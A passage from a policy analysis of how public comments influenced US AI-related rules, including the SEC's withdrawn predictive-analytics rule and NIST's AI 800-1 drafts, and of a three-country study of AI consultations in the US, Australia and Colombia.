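In December 2025, under President Trump, the department proposed removing the transparency requirements altogether as part of a wider effort to cut regulation. Under the previous administration, commenters had obtained narrower requirements in the 2023 final rule. A study would need to cover both the bargaining before that rule and the 2025 proposal to show how commenters reached a compromise that the department later proposed to undo.

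#### Predictive analytics in finance

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule in July 2023 for brokers and investment advisers that use predictive technology to interact with investors. For example, a trading app might learn which notifications make customers trade more often. The extra trading earns money for the broker but may harm the customers. Firms would have had to identify such conflicts of interest and eliminate them or neutralise their effect, rather than just disclose them.

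Industry commenters criticized the rule's broad definition of technology, which they feared would cover ordinary tools such as spreadsheets, and many asked the SEC to withdraw the rule. The SEC did so in June 2025, after a new president and a new SEC chairman had taken office, and at the same time withdrew 13 other proposals that had little to do with AI. The change in leadership explains the withdrawal of so many unrelated proposals much better than letters about any one of them do.

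The letters may still have helped by slowing the SEC down. It did not adopt the rule in the roughly 18 months between the proposal and the change of president. The proposed BIS reporting rule was also unfinished when the administration changed. Delay can therefore help a rule's opponents nearly as much as persuasion, if the next administration is friendlier to them.

#### Voluntary guidance on misuse

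NIST published the first draft of its guidance on misuse risk, AI 800-1, in July 2024. The draft advised developers of powerful general-purpose models on how to anticipate, measure and reduce the risk that someone would use a model to cause serious harm, for instance to help build a weapon. The second draft followed in January 2025, a few days before President Biden left office.

The second draft put more emphasis on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing models and tools. It also covered open models and companies other than the original developer in more detail, and added material on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. NIST presented the revision as a response to public feedback. Both drafts came from the same administration, so feedback is a more plausible explanation for the changes than politics.

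The emphasis on marginal risk matches a common argument for open weights. But NTIA, another part of the Commerce Department, had already used marginal risk in its July 2024 report on open weights. NIST could have taken the idea from NTIA, from commenters or from both. A researcher could credit a particular company only if its letter made a request specific enough to stand out from this wider debate.

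Companies had less reason to fight AI 800-1 than the other rules because it was voluntary. As with the RFIs, their agreement is therefore weak evidence of which legal duties they would accept.

### Three countries that asked the public about AI

Large organisations dominate much of this evidence, partly because they can propose precise wording and track a rule for years. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) instead examines whether governments listened to citizens, and compares consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia. The American case is NTIA's 2024 docket on open weights.

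| Country | Responses | Length of consultation | What the government published afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 326 | About a month | A report advising monitoring and no immediate restrictions |
| Australia | 510, of which 447 are public | About two months | An interim response describing comments and planned measures |
| Colombia | 73 | Just over a week | A final AI roadmap, six days after the consultation closed |

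Individuals sent 241 of the 326 American comments (74%), firms sent 30, and trade associations sent nine. NTIA asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Such a long list favours organisations that can pay someone to work through it.

Aaronson and Moreno placed each government on a scale of public participation. They found that all three had informed and consulted people and acknowledged their comments, but that none had been responsive. By their account, NTIA did not explain how the comments had shaped its report. Colombia's ministry told them it had incorporated public contributions, but its final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and identified no changes resulting from the consultation.

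The judgement on Australia seems too harsh. Aaronson and Moreno write that the government linked public concerns to specific measures, including a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards for AI. They also report that it responded to suggestions from an anonymous individual as well as from Salesforce and an insurance association. They don't say how much a policy must change for a government to count as responsive, so other researchers could reasonably classify Australia differently.

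Their complaint that less than 1% of each population took part is also not very informative. One per cent of Americans would be over three million people, and no agency could expect that many to respond to a technical question about model weights. Who responded matters more than the share who did, and their stronger criticism is that governments made little effort to reach people who don't already follow AI policy.

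A government can also do what many commenters wanted without explaining itself. Anonymous contributors to NTIA's docket strongly supported open-source AI, and NTIA recommended no immediate restrictions on open weights. This doesn't show that they persuaded the agency, but the lack of an explanation doesn't prove that officials ignored them. California's agency, by contrast, explained to its critics at length why it had refused to restore the protections they wanted.
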